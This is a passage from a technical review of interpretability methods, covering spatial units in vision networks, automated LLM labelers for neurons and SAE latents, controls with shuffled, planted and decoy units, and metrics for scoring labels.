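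In the trained VGG-16, many units at every depth satisfied these rules. Most had mixed selectivity, often for both place and direction. The untrained networks contained such units too. Luo and colleagues also trained linear decoders to predict the animal's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall. After training on 30 percent of the locations, the decoders predicted these values at the remaining locations much better than random guessing or always choosing the middle of the range. This was true even for decoders that used untrained networks, although the trained VGG-16 gave better predictions than its untrained version.

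eLife published the study with three reviews. One reviewer noticed that the walls of the virtual room had strong, distinctive features, so simple visual filters might be enough to identify a viewpoint. The problem extends beyond this room because each image depends entirely on the animal's position and viewing direction, and nearby viewpoints usually produce similar images. A single pixel that is bright whenever a window is in view could score well as a head-direction unit.

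Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for the decoders, as it was for the sentiment and geography probes. Applying the three rules to the pixels would show how many "spatial units" the images contain before a network processes them. Both convolutional networks and transformers succeeded, which also makes it less likely that one particular architecture creates the information.

Another reviewer argued that the rules were looser than the standards for real cells. Neuroscientists often require a place cell's activity to carry a certain amount of information about location, whereas these rules were very lenient and let a place unit's field cover half the area. The reviewer also found that the example head-direction units preferred certain locations, which real head-direction cells hardly do, and that the border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle. Place units that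 ignored direction would have been the most convincing, but they were a small minority.

The reviewer accepted the networks as a useful null hypothesis, but said that a claim about the brain also requires showing that the brain's cells do no better. A third reviewer objected that training the decoders to minimize spatial error turned an object-recognition network into a spatial one. This objection applies at most to the decoding results, because training the decoders did not change the networks' weights and so could not have created the spatial units.

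In a provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said they had not proposed a model of the brain. They argued that networks with no spatial purpose satisfy published criteria, so researchers should rule out this explanation before giving a newly found cell type a special role. They planned to blur the images to match rodents' eyesight and to try other environments.

The results show that the rules, as Luo and colleagues applied them, can't identify a spatial system. This doesn't mean that the place cells found in animals are equally unremarkable, because neuroscientists have also tested those cells by moving visual landmarks, turning off the lights and changing the cells' activity.

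### Whether the units are needed

To test whether the spatial units mattered for decoding, Luo and colleagues ranked them by each spatial score and removed more and more of the top-ranked units, training a new decoder on the remaining units each time. Removing many of the highest-scoring units hardly worsened the predictions, and removing the same number of random units gave similar results. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder did more harm, although decoding still worked after many of those were gone.

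This is good evidence that the highest-scoring units have no special role in decoding. It doesn't show that decoding works without spatial units, because so many units had some spatial tuning that many probably remained after the removals. In an invented example, suppose that 1,000 units each indicate the animal's position along a wall with an independent error of 1 meter. Averaging all of them reduces the typical error to

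$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.032 \text{ meters}$$

Removing any 500 units raises it only to about 0.045 meters. Every unit in this example is a place unit, and no particular group of them is necessary.

Face units gave a similar result. Baek and colleagues trained classifiers to detect faces from the activity of an untrained AlexNet. A classifier given only the 465 face units did about as well as one given all 43,264 units, but so did one given only the units selective for other objects. The face units were therefore enough for the task but not needed. This may be because units that prefer other objects, such as flowers, also respond differently to faces and chairs.

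Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, found that removing selective channels can do far more damage than removing random ones. They classified the channels of VGG-16 by whether they responded most to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures, and kept those that preferred the same emotion in two collections. From the fifth layer onwards, the trained network had more of these channels than a version with random weights. They then gave the trained network a new output layer that recognized emotions, and set the selective channels to zero. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how many of the unpleasant pictures the network finds with how often it is right when it labels a picture unpleasant. In the most affected layer, the score for unpleasant pictures in one collection fell from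 0.62 to 0.13. Setting the same number of random channels to zero had almost no effect.

These results are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues because the two experiments tested different things. Liu and colleagues appear to have kept the output layer fixed after training it, so their test shows whether that layer relied on the selective channels. Luo and colleagues trained a new decoder after each removal, so their test shows whether the remaining units contained enough information to make up for the missing ones. Removing the same units could therefore impair a fixed output layer but not a retrained decoder.

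When Nasr and Nieder also silenced the units that preferred zero, a classifier that judged the number of dots got worse specifically at recognizing empty images. But they had trained this classifier on the activity of number units, so the result shows only that the classifier used them. The network's own task was to name objects. To find out whether it uses number units for that task, researchers would have to silence them and test whether object recognition suffers more than when they silence other units that are equally active.

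## Testing the labeler on units whose meaning is known or absent

Researchers can calculate how often pure noise would pass the statistical test for number units. When the labeler is a language model that reads passages and names a category, they have to measure the equivalent rate instead, by giving the labeler some units whose meaning they already know and others that have no meaning.

### How an automated labeler works

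Most current pipelines descend from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the network and showed GPT-4 the 20 texts that most activated each neuron. Later pipelines follow the same steps, and each step includes a choice that can let the labeler prior influence the descriptions.

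The first choice is which passages to show the labeler. Bills and colleagues got better descriptions from the passages that activated a neuron most strongly than from random ones, on which most neurons are barely active. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source pipeline for SAE latents in 2024, compared the strongest passages with a sample from the latent's whole range of activation. Labels based only on the strongest passages were too narrow and did worse. In the legal example, showing only the strongest passages leaves out the novels and computer code that would have shown whether the unit responds to semicolons or to legal text, so the label depends on the labeler's prior.

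Researchers also have to mark where the unit is active. GPT-4 received each token on its own line, followed by its activation rescaled to 0–10. EleutherAI kept the text readable and put double angle brackets around the most active tokens, as in "he was <<over the moon>> to find". If the threshold for bracketing is low, the brackets may enclose a whole clause, and the labeler can pick whichever word fits a label it was already likely to give.

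The prompt can add assumptions. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts. One has the labeler complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find", which presupposes that the neuron detects something, and mainly one thing. All three prompts also include sample answers, which show the labeler what a good label looks like.

Asking the labeler for more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. When EleutherAI had it list notable tokens and shared features before answering, its labels became vaguer. In one case, information about the unit's effects was more useful. A latent was active on assorted function words and punctuation, and Llama found no interesting pattern. When shown the tokens that the latent made more likely, such as "she" and "her", Llama revised its description to include female pronouns, a connection that no selection of input passages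 would have revealed.

The last choice is whether the labeler writes freely or picks from a list. Boggust and colleagues tried a compromise, a small formal language for labels. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches every form of a word, and a "field" matches words from one domain, such as colors. A context can restrict any of these, so that a color word counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". The labels were about as accurate as free text and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for the two free-text prompts. But the prompts also contained different numbers of passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

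Such a language would help with latents like the one for "rules" in the untrained network, which Llama described as references to guidelines and regulations. The labeler would have to choose between the symbol "rules" and a field of regulations, which belong in different categories, though it could still choose the wrong one. The vocabulary also depends on the latents used to build it. Boggust and colleagues surveyed thousands by hand and added elements until they could describe all the ones they examined. The vocabulary describes only text that activates a latent, so it can't express that a latent promotes female pronouns.

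### Labelers that read activations

Natural language autoencoders don't need a set of example passages. One model, the verbalizer, turns activations into four or five short statements, and another turns the statements back into activations. The statements could allow accurate reconstruction without being readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

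The labeler prior can enter through these summaries. The prompt tells Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and suggests features to consider, including syntactic constraints, genre and tone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, and they did not study these biases carefully. The summaries' style persisted through the rest of training. If their emphasis on certain kinds of features persisted too, a researcher who sorted the verbalizer's statements and found many about syntax and genre might partly be counting the prompt's suggestions.

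The verbalizer also invents things. In an example from Anthropic, it claimed that a text included "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase the text did not contain. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighboring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. All these checks compare claims with the input text, so researchers can't use them to verify claims about the model's internal reasoning.

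Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced invented claims by having a language model reward true claims and penalize false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. When they did this throughout training, the statements became vague and hedged, presumably because vague statements are seldom false. Categories built on such statements would have few outright errors but might not separate one type of unit from another.

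Some verbalizers answer a researcher's question about the activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) objects that these models can give plausible answers without using the activations. It proposes having one model turn the activations into text without seeing the question, and a second model answer from that text alone.

### Finding connections in weak evidence

A labeler given twenty unrelated passages should report that they have nothing in common. Experiments outside interpretability suggest that language models may have difficulty with this. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models three tasks from psychology, with 100 runs per model, and recruited 100 people for each task.

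In one task, people and models read about good and bad deeds in two communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so the ratio was the same. People chose the smaller community 46 percent of the time, and the models chose it 15 percent of the time on average. In a similar task about investing in companies, the figures were 40 percent for people and 31 percent for the models.

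Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer, but a preference for the larger community isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who begins with no idea how often its members behave well, and treats every rate as equally likely, should estimate

$$\frac{18+1}{26+2} \approx 0.68 \quad \text{for the larger community and} \quad \frac{9+1}{13+2} \approx 0.67 \quad \text{for the smaller}$$

In a more persuasive follow-up test, the larger community had 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, which gave it a lower estimate than the smaller community (0.65 against 0.67). Four models still chose the smaller community only 22 to 35 percent of the time. But the two estimates are so close that a cautious chooser might reasonably prefer the community with more evidence.

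The third task is closer to labeling. Subjects read about events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge in emails and a decision about a promotion, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning uncertain. People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. Newer models did not consistently give more cautious ratings. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. The models did respond to evidence, since the four models tested gave ratings of about 2.6 when the order of events was evidence against a connection. They leaned towards a connection when the evidence was ambiguous, and a labeler's evidence is also ambiguous when its passages share a few accidental similarities.

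The models' ratings exceeded the human rating by about 24 percent, or about 11 percent when the models reasoned step by step. But step-by-step reasoning also made EleutherAI's labels vaguer, so researchers would have to test whether it helps a particular labeler.

Mai and colleagues then used SAE latents to investigate the cause. They report that "analytical" latents became more active when a prompt urged the models to consider uncertainty. GPT-4o had suggested the categories after seeing the latents' activations and a description of the task, and human experts saw its suggestions when they assigned the latents to categories. A labeler who didn't know what the latents were supposed to explain, as both GPT-4o and the experts did, would have provided better evidence.

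### Shuffled evidence

One way to test the labeler is to keep a unit's passages but move its activation values to random tokens. If the labeler gives the same label, the label didn't depend on which tokens activated the unit. It may still be right, because the unit's activations determined which passages the labeler was given. For example, the label "legal text" could survive the shuffle and be right for a unit that responds to legal text in general, but it would be wrong for a unit that responds to semicolons, even if all of that unit's passages were legal text.

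A stronger shuffle replaces the passages as well. The labeler gets random passages from the same collection, with the same number of marked tokens and the same spread of values, but the marks are placed arbitrarily. These units are empty, so any label other than "unclassified" is an error. If the labeler calls 3 percent of 1,000 empty units "reasoning", labeler error could account for most of a finding that 5 percent of real latents are reasoning latents. The experimenter should mix the empty units with the real ones so that the labeler can't treat them as a separate task.

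De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) included a similar control in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They trained a model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction, which can be checked by running the passages through the network. GPT-5.6 Sol then read eight passages for each direction and picked its concept from ten candidates. It was right for 95.8 percent of 334 concepts. When given passages written for a different concept, it never picked the original one. When given passages the model wrote before this training, it was right 19.5 percent of the time, almost twice the 10 percent expected from guessing. Using 10 percent as the baseline would therefore have overestimated what the weakest method could do.

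Shuffling can also show how much a verbalizer uses the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some verbalizers on activations paired with the correct summaries and others on activations paired with randomized summaries. The difference in final error indicates how much information about the text the verbalizer gets from the activations. They used this difference to choose a technical setting, but it would also identify a verbalizer that mostly writes plausible summaries regardless of its input.

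### Planted units

Shuffled evidence can expose labels the evidence doesn't support, but measuring how often the labeler misses a real category or mistakes a cue for a concept requires units with a known meaning. Researchers can often make such units with a few lines of code. To test for the error in the legal example, they could define a unit that equals 1 on every semicolon and 0 elsewhere, run it over the same texts, select its passages in the usual way, and check whether the labeler answers "legal text".

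Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a benchmark of more than 2,000 planted functions, of which 1,000 work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters. Others imitate neurons that respond to a subject, such as plants and botany. To create one, they told a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word is associated with the subject and 0 if not. The unit's activation is

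$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. They then checked that the planted meaning was really there. Across 140 subjects, words that people had linked to the subject averaged 0.85, and words linked to other subjects averaged 0.08.

The labelers could not see how the functions worked, but could test them on inputs. The best one, an agent that designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. The labelers tended to find the general rule but miss local exceptions, as in a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. Missing such an exception may not matter when sorting units into broad types. The 48 percent also covers mathematical functions unlike anything in a catalogue of topics, so it isn't an estimate of how often a labeler puts latents in the wrong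 category.

Planted units are useful only if they are about as hard to label as real ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test of SASC, a labeler that summarizes the short phrases that most activate a unit. SASC recovered 88 percent of planted concepts, but only about 67 percent when the experimenters added a lot of noise or restricted the texts. Atkinson and Feucht say even these figures may be too high, because the texts came from the same dataset as the planted concepts. A general collection might contain few passages that show a concept clearly.

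Researchers can test a verbalizer by planting a known meaning inside the network. This also addresses the objection that the verbalizer might only be rewriting the text the network is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. They could not have copied it from the models' answers, though they might have guessed it from the hints.

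Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, either from the text itself or from a verbalizer's statements about Qwen's activations. Qwen was more accurate with the statements for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, so the activations seem to contain information that Qwen doesn't report when it reads the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. If a labeler that strong sees the text as well as the activations, a correct label may show only what the labeler can infer from the text.

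### Decoy categories and the "confusion" latent

A decoy is a category on the list that no unit should fit. For instance, researchers could remove every passage about chess from their texts but leave "chess" among the options. Every latent the labeler puts there is then an error. If it puts none there, it may still be misusing other categories, because "chess" is narrow and the labeler may resort much more readily to broad categories such as "reasoning" or "emotion". Broad decoys would be more informative, but it is hard to remove every trace of a broad concept from a large collection of texts.

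A real category can also include units that don't belong in it. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for latents that make a model write with a particular emotion. They added a latent's direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it wrote, and had five other language models each choose one of 12 emotions for the resulting text. A latent qualified if at least three of the five judges agreed on the emotion in at least four of seven texts, and no other emotion won more than one.

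Presa and de Oliveira also tested two latents picked at random, with no known connection to emotion. For one of these, the judges chose "confusion" in six of the seven texts, because the latent made the writing incoherent and they had no option for incoherent text. By the rule above, it would have entered the catalogue as a confusion latent. Presa and de Oliveira caught the error because they knew the latent was a control, and they now recommend random controls in every test of this kind.

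The case undermines one of their own arguments. They calculate that judges answering at random would match an emotion only about once in a thousand tests, and conclude that their catalogue can't be due to chance. That calculation assumes that the judges err independently. Here they made the same mistake about the same texts, so requiring a majority gave little protection. A better baseline is the rate at which random latents qualify, but two per test are far too few to measure it. If neither qualifies, the true rate could still be as high as 78 percent, since

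$$(1 - 0.78)^2 \approx 0.05$$

With 100 random latents and no false matches, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3 percent. The random latents should also disrupt the writing about as much as the latents under study, because some errors occur only when the text starts to break down. Some random latents will have a meaning that nobody has catalogued, so researchers should inspect those that qualify before counting them as errors.

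### Reworded and reordered lists

If a label depends on the evidence, it should stay the same when researchers reorder or reword the list of categories without changing what the categories mean. They can give the labeler the same passages several times, shuffling the categories each time, and count how many latents change category. They can also reword the definitions, or keep the definitions and replace the category names with letters. If "reasoning" loses half its latents when it is renamed "category D", the labeler had been assigning those latents because of the name.

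Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rephrasing a question shifted scores for verbalizers that answer questions by up to 10 percent. In one test, they replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a leading question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern, so the rewording was hardly neutral.

Changing a category's definition can change its count without either count being wrong. Presa and de Oliveira had their five judges look for first-person accounts of experience in 25 texts. Only one text qualified when disclaimers such as "I am a machine" were not allowed, and nine did when a disclaimer could come first. A category's share is meaningless without the exact definition, and researchers should compare shares only if they used the same one.

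### Correcting a category's share

Once researchers have measured the labeler's errors, they can correct a category's share for them. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let π be the true share of a category, s the rate at which the labeler recognizes its members, and f the rate at which it assigns other units to it by mistake. The observed share q is then

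$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \quad \text{so} \quad \pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In an invented case, the labeler gives the label "emotion" to 90 percent of planted emotion units and 30 percent of empty units. It also gives that label to 36 percent of the real latents. The corrected share is

$$\pi = \frac{0.36 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.10$$

Only 10 percent of the latents are emotion latents, although the labeler reported more than three times as many.

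This estimate assumes that the labeler recognizes real emotion latents as often as planted ones. Real ones are probably harder to recognize, and if the labeler recognized only 60 percent of them, the true share would be 20 percent. The estimate also assumes that the labeler mistakes latents from other categories for emotion as often as it does empty units. The result is very sensitive to this rate. If it were 35 percent for the real non-emotion latents, the true share would be about 2 percent, and if it were 25 percent, the share would be about 17 percent. Planted syntax and topic units would show whether the labeler mistakes those for emotion more or less often than empty ones. The method also requires s to be larger than f, because a labeler that applies "emotion" equally often to emotion units and to others provides no information about the share.

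Sampling error matters too. Suppose the researchers labeled 1,000 real latents, 100 planted units and 100 empty units. The standard error of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{1000} + \pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{100} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{100}} \approx 0.073$$

The 95 percent interval runs from zero to about 24 percent, so the data don't show that any emotion latents exist. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the empty units. With 1,000 of them, the interval would narrow to between 3 and 17 percent. Adding planted units would barely narrow it.

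The same errors affect comparisons with null networks. If s and f are equal for both kinds of network, the false positives cancel, but the observed difference between the shares is (s − f) times the true difference, or 60 percent of it. A noisy labeler can therefore hide a real effect of training. If it makes more false positives on one kind of network, it can also make an effect appear where there is none.

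The correction applies only to the share, not to individual labels. Among 1,000 latents with a true share of 10 percent, the labeler would correctly identify 90 of the 100 emotion latents and wrongly label 270 of the other 900 as emotion latents. Three out of four latents in its "emotion" category would not belong there, and the researchers couldn't use the formula to identify them.

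## Scoring labels so that vague and wrong ones lose

Correcting a category's share doesn't show which labels are wrong, so researchers also score each label. They usually give a second language model, the scorer, only the label and some new passages, and measure how well the scorer predicts the unit's activity. A wrong label can still get a high score if the passages or the scoring formula are unsuitable.

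### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the scorer predicts how active the unit is on every token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. This is expensive, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, who built EleutherAI's pipeline, proposed cheaper tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They reasoned that a latent is active in less than 0.01 percent of passages, so a good label should above all separate active passages from inactive ones. In detection, the scorer decides whether each whole passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on random transformers, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that using detection and open models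 cuts the cost about 150-fold.

Comparing detection and fuzzing scores can show what is wrong with a label. Suppose a latent that activates on semicolons is labeled "legal text", and its active test passages are all contracts. The scorer would do well on detection, because it only has to pick out the contracts, but badly on fuzzing, because the label doesn't indicate whether semicolons or other tokens should be marked. Paulo and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a label names the right token but not the context it has to appear in. Such a label can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection, especially if the token is common.

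The same score can mean different things on different test sets. *SAEBench* tests each latent on 14 passages, 10 of them random, and reports the share that the scorer classifies correctly. Random passages hardly ever activate a latent, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would get about 71 percent. The same strategy would get 50 percent on the test in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), which used 10 active and 10 inactive passages. A score of 71 percent on *SAEBench* may therefore be worthless, though it would be respectable on the balanced test. *Sparse Transformer* used that test on a small language model built so that only eight neurons per layer can be active at a time. Its neurons averaged 87 percent, compared with 61 percent in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

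Individual scores are also much less stable than averages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one arbitrary choice at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. When they drew different example passages from the same texts, the correlation was 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation in Pythia-160M. The ten latents with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random selections would. Fuzzing was unreliable even when they only reworded the labels, with a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.82 for detection.

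Some of this instability may arise because the latents are about equally easy to describe, so a little noise can change their ranking. The average detection score was more stable, staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. Researchers who keep the pipeline fixed can therefore use these scores to compare large groups of latents, but they need many more passages per latent to decide which individual labels to trust.

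### The common form of the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 published evaluation methods into one form. Each method uses a metric to compare two lists with one entry per input. The activation vector holds the unit's activations, and the concept vector records whether each input contains the concept in the label. In simulation, the concept vector holds the scorer's predictions and the metric is correlation. When Bau and colleagues labeled AlexNet's neurons, the concept vector came from people's markings and the metric was IoU.

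The choice of metric determines which wrong labels do well. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary neuron and six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so the right label is "pet". Let A be the set of images that activate the neuron and C the set that contain the concept. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \quad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

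| Label | Images with the concept | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, and recall doesn't count the three animal images that don't activate it. "Dog" and "cat" each have perfect precision because every image of a dog or cat activates the neuron, and the active images that a narrow label misses don't affect precision. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

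Recall here means the share of active inputs that contain the concept, because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Researchers who treat the unit as a detector of the concept call the same quantity precision. Readers need to check how each paper defines the two terms before comparing figures.

Many evaluations measure only recall. The most common human test is probably to show people a unit's strongest inputs and ask whether the label fits them. The topic rule in the invented scheme also uses only active passages, so nobody checks whether the latent is inactive on other passages about the same subject. The label "English prose" would have passed for nearly every latent. Adding more active passages wouldn't help, because the evidence against a broad label is in the inactive ones.

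### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two errors in the pets example into tests for metrics. Both tests start from a unit and its correct concept vector. The Missing Labels test changes a random half of the vector's ones to zeros, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds ones at random until there are twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable metric should give the altered vector a lower score than the correct one.

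They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if this happened for more than 90 percent of units in both tests. It had to do so for real units from image and language models and for simulated units that matched their concepts exactly. Of the 18 metrics, five passed, two gave inconclusive results and eleven failed. The results for the real units include the following:

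| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passed |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passed |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passed |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passed |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passed |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Favors broad labels |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Favors broad labels |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Favors broad labels |
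| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Favors narrow labels |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Favors narrow labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Failed both |

AUC is another name for AUROC. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at each threshold for counting the concept as present. F1 combines precision and recall in one number. It always ranks labels in the same order as IoU because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU).

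Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but it depends on a unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity went from being among the best metrics at identifying the right labels to having almost no ability to identify them. The addition makes no functional difference, because the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the average first. It also did best overall when the team tested how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. However, most of the units in that comparison were output neurons, which may be easier to label than neurons inside a network.

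### Why AUC and top-and-random samples fail on rare concepts

Most of the failures happen when a concept is rare, as it is for most SAE latents. In an invented example, a latent is active on 100 passages out of 100,000. The correct label describes exactly those 100. Two other labels also cover all of them, but one fits 200 passages in total and the other 1,000. If a label either fits a passage or doesn't, its AUC is

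$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{recall} + \frac{\text{inactive passages that don't fit the label}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

| Label (invented example) | Passages that fit it | AUC | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice too broad | 200 | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Ten times too broad | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The broadest label has a nearly perfect AUC, even though the latent is inactive on nine out of ten passages that fit it. These 900 errors barely lower the AUC because they make up less than 1% of the 99,900 inactive passages.

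Sampling can hide the same errors from a metric that would otherwise catch them. In a top-and-random sample, half the passages are those that activate the unit most strongly and the other half come from the whole collection at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. The broadest label wrongly covers 0.9 percent of the collection, so the probability that none of the 25 random passages exposes an error is

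$$(1 - 0.009)^{25} \approx 0.80$$

If the latent is either on or off, a label that is ten times too broad would get a perfect score 80 percent of the time, even when scored by correlation. With five random passages, as in Bills and colleagues' simulation score, it would do so 96 percent of the time.

Researchers still use such samples. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a test of labels for crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that learn one dictionary for several layers or models. A language model used each label to judge 10 of the latent's strongest tokens and 15 random ones. On average, it recognized at least 88 percent of the active tokens and rejected at least 88 percent of the others. The second figure doesn't rule out broad labels, because even the broadest label in the invented example would reject over 99 percent of inactive passages.

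Counting each of the 25 random passages as 4,000 would correct the sampling bias, but the estimate would be very noisy. Most samples would give an estimate of zero errors, and most of the rest would give about 4,000. Searching the collection for passages that fit the label works much better. If the label were ten times too broad, only about five of 50 such passages would activate the latent.

A language model can also write passages to fit the label. Researchers often compare these with ordinary passages and count all the ordinary ones as lacking the concept, although some contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this builds a Missing Labels problem into the data. They suggest using generated passages to measure precision and existing passages to measure recall.

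### An audit of GPT-4's labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both quantities for GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. To measure how often a fitting phrase activated each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. The researchers then searched a large collection for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label.

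Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. More than a third of the phrases that fit a label did not activate the neuron, and half of the phrases that activated it did not fit the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

This standard is harsher than the one Bills and colleagues set themselves, because it counted any activation above zero, while the labels described strong activations. But the broad labels failed for the reason shown in the last calculation. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the label "2000 and 2001". Five random passages would almost never include "2001", so the label could get a perfect simulation score with a precision of 0.5. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with the simulation score. A strong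 correlation was unlikely because every simulation score was between 0.8 and 1, but the score evidently didn't show which of these high-scoring labels were accurate.

Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from the test, so labels were not penalized for being unclear about them. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves it unclear whether 1995 fits. To penalize vagueness, researchers could have several scorers fill in the concept vector before anyone looks at the activations, and keep the inputs they disagree about. A vague label would then predict the activations on those inputs badly.

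Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. In their example, if certain neurons carry the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing their values with those from the same prompt about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They tried such swaps on tasks like converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as random neurons. They did better on numbers, but still far worse than neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words. The layers did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels identified them poorly.

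The exact error rates are now mainly of historical interest, because stronger models write the labels, researchers more often label SAE latents than neurons, and pipelines such as EleutherAI's include weakly active and inactive passages. The change of unit seems to have helped. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) had a language model name units in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B from passages of clinical trial documents, then had a second model use each name to find the active passages in a new set. For units chosen to predict whether a trial would be completed, 46 percent of the names of SAE latents passed this test, against 25 percent for neurons and 20 percent for random directions. These figures fell to 25, 7 and 4 percent when the test included passages on which the units were only weakly active, so even for latents, names that fit the strongest examples often don't fit the rest.

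### Scoring a unit on another unit's label

A score also needs a baseline from labels that have nothing to do with the unit. The simplest way to get one is to give each unit another unit's label and repeat the test. When Huang and colleagues paired GPT-4's labels with random neurons, the average F1 was 0.00.

Another test gave wrong names high scores for neurons and random directions. Shen had a language model write five passages to fit each name, then counted the share on which the unit's activation exceeded half its maximum on the example passages. On passages written for a different unit's name, the share was 2 to 4 percent for SAE latents, but 36 to 66 percent for neurons and random directions, because these are active on almost any text.

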